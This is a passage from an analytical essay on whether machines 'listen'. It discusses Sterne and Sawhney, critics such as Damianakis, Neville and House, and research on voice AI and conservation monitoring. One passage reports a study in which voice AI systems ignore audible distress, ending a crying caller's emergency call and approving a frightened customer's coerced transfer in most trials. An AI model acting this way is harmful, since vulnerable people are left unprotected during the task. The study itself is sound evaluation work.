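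The emotion results don't show that software can detect lies. Five people can agree that a speaker sounds dishonest and be wrong, so a fair test of lie detection needs independent knowledge of the facts. Even a detector that passed such a test could do harm by flagging honest people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 callers to an insurance company are lying, and a detector catches 80 per cent of the liars but wrongly flags 20 per cent of the honest callers. It would flag 16 liars and 196 honest people. The emotion results don't weaken what Sterne and Sawhney said about lie detection, and the two were right to worry about companies using such tools as if they worked.

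### Do the systems still classify and predict?

"Classify" describes the glass detector well, since the detector can only choose from its list, but the word fits newer systems less well. SALMONN, which the *ABHINAYA* team used for one of its sound-only entries, joins audio encoders to a large language model, so a person can play it a recording and ask a question about it in ordinary words. It can be made to choose among eight emotions, but it can also describe a piece of music or what seems to be happening in a street, without a list of possible answers written beforehand.

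The word "predict" has lasted better. A model of this kind still produces its answer one token at a time, as Whisper does. Many models that hold spoken conversations also predict short units of audio, which another component turns into a voice. But Sterne and Sawhney had speech recognition in mind, where the software predicts what a speaker is likely to say next. Producing a suitable reply in conversation is a different task, even if the mechanism is similar. "Prediction" describes how the system produces its output, but very little of what it can do.

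Whether any of this bears on Sterne's question depends on what "listening" means. If it means grasping what sounds mean, better performance is relevant evidence, and a system that can answer unexpected questions about a recording has a stronger claim to be listening than Audrey did with its ten digits. If it means finding something out on someone's behalf, accuracy makes the system more useful to that person but doesn't change who that person is. A flawless transcript of the call between Montreal and Kolkata would have saved Sterne and Sawhney some corrections, but it wouldn't have changed Otter's terms of service.

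## How the essay compares with other writing, and who has responded

Few writers have discussed Sterne's essay directly, and those who have did so briefly. The clearest examples are Konstantinos Damianakis, a music researcher at Goldsmiths in London, and Stephen Neville. Both agree with Sterne and use the essay as a starting point for their own arguments, without testing its reasoning. Many more people have written about whether machines listen, some before Sterne, and they disagree with each other more sharply.

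### Two direct responses

Damianakis (2024), in *Spiralling Out of a Shell*, cites the essay twice. The first citation supports a remark that researchers and practitioners hardly agree on what machine listening is. The second matters more because it gives Sterne's reason for bringing in power. Sterne connected machine listening with "corporate attempts to enclose more and more domains of human interaction" and with state surveillance. Damianakis joins this to the sentence about a theory of power with the bracketed words "and thus", so the link is partly Damianakis's own. Still, the passage suggests that Sterne's claim was more historical than the remarks on technique imply. On that reading, machine listening needs a theory of power because of who builds and uses it now, not because all listening involves power, and the claim might need revising if other people came to control the technology.

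Damianakis also adopts Sterne's complaint that most debates about machine listening share a human-centred idea of listening. This idea is common in computer music. Rowe took people as the only available model of a successful music listener. In 2011 Casey, who had helped name the MIT group, still described the goal as computers "capable of humanlike hearing and decision making". Damianakis objects that engineers have no single human way of listening to copy, because people hear differently from one another.

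Damianakis explains what such a model does by drawing on the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who argued that Western thought produces its idea of the human by repeatedly picking out some trait, most often language, and excluding whatever lacks it. In the eighteenth century, mute children who had grown up among animals were excluded in this way. Damianakis thinks that claims about intelligence or musical listening can create the same kind of exclusion. This argument goes well beyond the passages of Sterne that Damianakis quotes.

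The criticism is a little hard on Rowe, whose program had to make sense to a human audience. Dropping the human model also leaves the question of power unresolved, as Damianakis's own central example shows. Oyster farmers in Tasmania have fitted oysters with sensors and compare the readings from the animals' bodies with data about the surroundings to raise better oysters. Nobody expects the oysters to perceive as people do, but the farmers still decide what the data is for. Damianakis composed *The Spiral*, a piece for piano and software, around the idea of this half-mechanical oyster.

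"Echoing" Sterne's call to treat listening as a set of techniques, Neville builds a theory of technological change on it. Companies often push products onto people without consulting them, which Neville calls "authoritarian diffusion". Neville argues that they do this most readily when they fail to notice that people already have their own techniques. Listening is especially vulnerable because most people regard it as a soft skill. When a crisis counsellor lets a silence go on, for example, an outsider may not recognise this as a learned technique.

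This gives Sterne's idea a practical use, though it probably explains less than Neville suggests. Companies also automate bookkeeping and translation, which people recognise as technical work, so the cost of wages may account for much of the rush to automate call centres. Neville mentions that McDonald's withdrew AI order-taking from its drive-throughs after videos of its mistakes spread in 2024. He takes this to show that the company cannot do without human listeners, but one product's failure in 2024 is poor evidence that this is true now.

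Sterne's definition starts with turning sound into data, but Neville thinks researchers have defined the subject too narrowly around microphones and signal processing. One chapter of Neville's dissertation is about Crisis Text Line, whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Every counsellor Neville interviewed believed they could listen over text. Many young people prefer texting because it feels safer and more anonymous than speaking. Software that sorts the service's messages falls outside Sterne's definition because the service handles no audio. Neville's study includes it because "listening" in everyday speech can mean meeting one's responsibilities to another person, with or without sound.

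This is the closest either response comes to an objection, and it follows from Sterne's own premise. If listening is a set of techniques, it is hard to see why all of them should need an ear. But using "listening" for all attentive reading obscures a difference between text and sound. People have to type a message before anyone can read it, while a microphone also picks up whoever happens to be in the room.

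### The word in engineering papers

Neville also writes that engineers and developers don't use the term "machine listening", but some do. *Synergy Between Human and Machine Approaches to Sound/Scene Recognition and Processing* (Heller, Elizalde and colleagues, 2023) opens with it. Laurie Heller is a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, and two of her three co-authors were at Microsoft. The paper summarises a session at a signal-processing conference a few months after Sterne's essay appeared, and does not cite Sterne.

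Heller and colleagues describe machine listening as attempting a task that is "fundamentally human-performable, and performed by humans". This defines machine listening by its task and leaves open how the computer performs it. An engineer can train a system on data alone, imitate human hearing in detail, or use knowledge of human perception to guide the training. Heller and colleagues favour the last approach. An ordinary classifier treats its labels as unrelated, so mistaking a dog for a wolf is as bad as mistaking it for a drill. One team in the session used text to work out how close the labels are in meaning, then trained a network on those relationships. The network's groupings of sounds came closer to people's judgements of similarity. Another team gave a classifier a hierarchy of sound categories and got no improvement.

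The human listener is a benchmark here, which engineers hope eventually to beat. Damianakis objects to using people as the standard, but human perception is the right standard for some of the applications Heller and colleagues have in mind, namely hearing aids and alerts for important sounds. People can't serve as a benchmark for a task that no person can do. A company that claims to detect an illness from the voice needs to check its results against medical records, because a panel of listeners could not identify the illness.

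Neville's remark contains some truth. Ancona (2025), in *Ontologies of Sound in Neural Network Engineering*, counted words in 131 papers on sound and music from the first two months of that year. "Listening" appeared in 43 per cent of them, and about two-fifths of those papers used it only once. Ancona calls listening "hardly a relevant category" in the sample. The study left out most research on speech, and its counts do not separate listening by computers from listening by people.

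"Understanding" was far more common, with 621 uses in 92 of the papers. The phrase "music understanding" appeared 134 times, for tasks such as classifying a song's genre or detecting its key. Ancona finds this peculiar, because in ordinary language understanding music involves more than sorting it. Anyone who shares Sterne's interest in human words for machines might now learn more by studying "understanding".

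### Do machines listen?

Some writers readily apply the word "listening" to machines. Jackson, Courneya and Heys (2026) count computer systems among the "listening subjects" in *Listening In*, a book about audio surveillance and AI. Brian House (2017) makes a more unusual argument in *Machine Listening: WaveNet, Media Materialism, and Rhythmanalysis*, where he insists that even a phonograph listens.

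House had found a tape from the late 1940s on which his grandmother spoke with a Pennsylvanian accent he had never known her to have. The tape also wobbled. House takes such imperfections as the mark of a listener, which he describes as "a body that undergoes a physical change when it hears" and that expresses the change in what it later plays back. House thought WaveNet, a speech generator from Google's DeepMind, went further. Its makers trained it on 44 hours of recordings from 109 speakers, and it produces audio one sample at a time. With no text to read, it babbles, breathes and smacks its lips, and it even reproduces the acoustics of the recording rooms.

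House's definition applies equally to people and machines, since sound leaves a mark on both. It is broad because it requires neither attention nor understanding. Only the condition about later playback keeps it from counting a window cracked by an explosion as a listener.

The definition also has a consequence for services like Otter that House does not draw. A speech recogniser's settings are normally fixed by the time customers use it, so their voices alter it only if the company trains a later version on the recordings. In House's sense, the software would do its most important listening when the company takes the data, which is also where Sterne and Sawhney found fault with Otter's terms. House raised similar questions in 2017, asking who WaveNet's 109 speakers were, what conditions they had worked under and which communities they came from.

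The Machine Listening collective, which Parker and Dockray founded with Joel Stern in 2020, gave its answer in *Against the coming world of listening machines*. Its members wrote that machine listening "isn't exactly listening either", referring to computers, whose methods have little in common with ears or with the way people make meaning. If listening requires a subject, computers do not yet listen. The members also wrote that "we are all machine listeners now", referring to people, who live among these systems and adapt to them. Somebody who repeats a request to a smart speaker in a flatter, clearer voice is already listening to themselves as they imagine the machine does.

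The collective was not satisfied with simply denying that machines listen, because that denial assumes its conclusion by taking human listening as the standard. Its members offered two alternatives. One is to speak of "listening effects" and ask what it means to live with systems that act as if they were listening. The other is to say that machines listen "operationally", to identify or trigger something rather than to understand it. The second comes close to the idea of listening as finding something out on another's behalf, but it leaves out whoever wanted the operation done. Sterne's claim about power would include that person.

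Writers use the distinction between hearing and listening in opposite ways, so it does not settle the matter either. In Sounding Out!'s *Hate & Non-Human Listening, an Introduction* (2026), the musicologist Kathryn Agnes Huether uses "nonhuman listening" to mean a technical operation that acts on sound "without ever hearing it". She cites Sterne for an older argument about the supposed immediacy of sound, so her essay is not a response to the 2022 essay.

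Huether's most disturbing example, the Parsley Massacre of 1937, involves no computer. Dominican soldiers made suspected Haitians say *perejil*, the Spanish for parsley, and often killed those who pronounced it differently. The soldiers heard every word but cared only about classifying the speaker. Huether accepts that nonhuman listening amplifies an older logic. The example makes "nonhuman" a doubtful name for this kind of listening, and supports Sterne and Sawhney's warning against contrasting authentic human listening with machine listening.

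The engineers Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) draw the line between hearing and listening the other way round in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*. They tested four systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba that take in speech and reply in speech. In one test, the system played an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call, and the caller cried while insisting that nothing was wrong. Each of the four systems ended the call routinely in all five attempts. In another test, a bank customer authorised an $8,400 transfer in a frightened voice, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 attempts.

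Three of the four systems could reliably detect the emotion when the researchers asked about it. When the researchers told the systems not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested distress or coercion, they referred the frightened customer's transfer to other staff in 15 of 20 attempts, but kept the line open for the crying caller in only one of 20. The voices were synthetic and each situation had only a few trials, but the emotion was audible, since all five human listeners recognised the intended emotion in every emotional clip.

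For Bartelds and colleagues, then, a system hears if it can detect a tone of voice, and listens if the tone affects what it does. This doesn't quite fit any of the three meanings of "listen" above. Their listener responds for the good of the person speaking, which is close to what Neville's crisis counsellors mean by listening.

The experiment also bears on Sterne's claim about power, although it was not designed to, because even in a laboratory, someone testing whether a machine listens has to decide whose interests count. To score the systems, the researchers had to decide what a dispatcher or a bank officer ought to do, and they relied on guidance from an emergency-call association and an American consumer regulator. A bank that cared more about speed than about frightened customers could have counted the same 19 approvals as successes.

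### Listening to the environment

Parker (2025), in *The Planetization of Machine Listening*, examines the use of machine listening in conservation projects. Parker thinks these projects are extremely likely to keep expanding, driven by the ambition to automatically monitor the whole planet. Much of the argument is economic. The field already depends on large technology companies for its basic infrastructure, and those companies could use conservation work to improve their image. If governments and investors succeed in creating markets in biodiversity, investors would also have a direct financial interest in analysing the sounds of a habitat. Parker also argues that automated listening tends to expand under capitalism because it aims to capture all the information there is.

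This makes the bird program on a garden laptop seem less harmless. If a landowner ran the same program in a forest and sold credits based on the results, the program might help decide who could farm or hunt there. Parker warns of environmental decisions that conflict with democratic accountability and have "a definite imperial flavor".

Parker's alternative is a less "hungry", more plural and "situated" form of machine listening. Parker still calls it listening, which Sterne's title puts in doubt. If listening requires experience, a modest local system listens no more than a planetary one does, and calling it "situated" doesn't change that. The proposal makes better sense if listening is a set of techniques, because people can change the techniques and who chooses them. For example, if a village decided which species to record, kept the recordings and could switch the microphones off, its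 practice would differ from a technology company's even if both used identical software.

Parker and Dockray had defended the word "listening" for its political associations, so the phrase "situated machine listening" is a call for political change and does not depend on a discovery about what computers experience. It could still mislead people, because it sounds considerate whoever uses it, and a company could put it on its website without giving the village control of the off switch.
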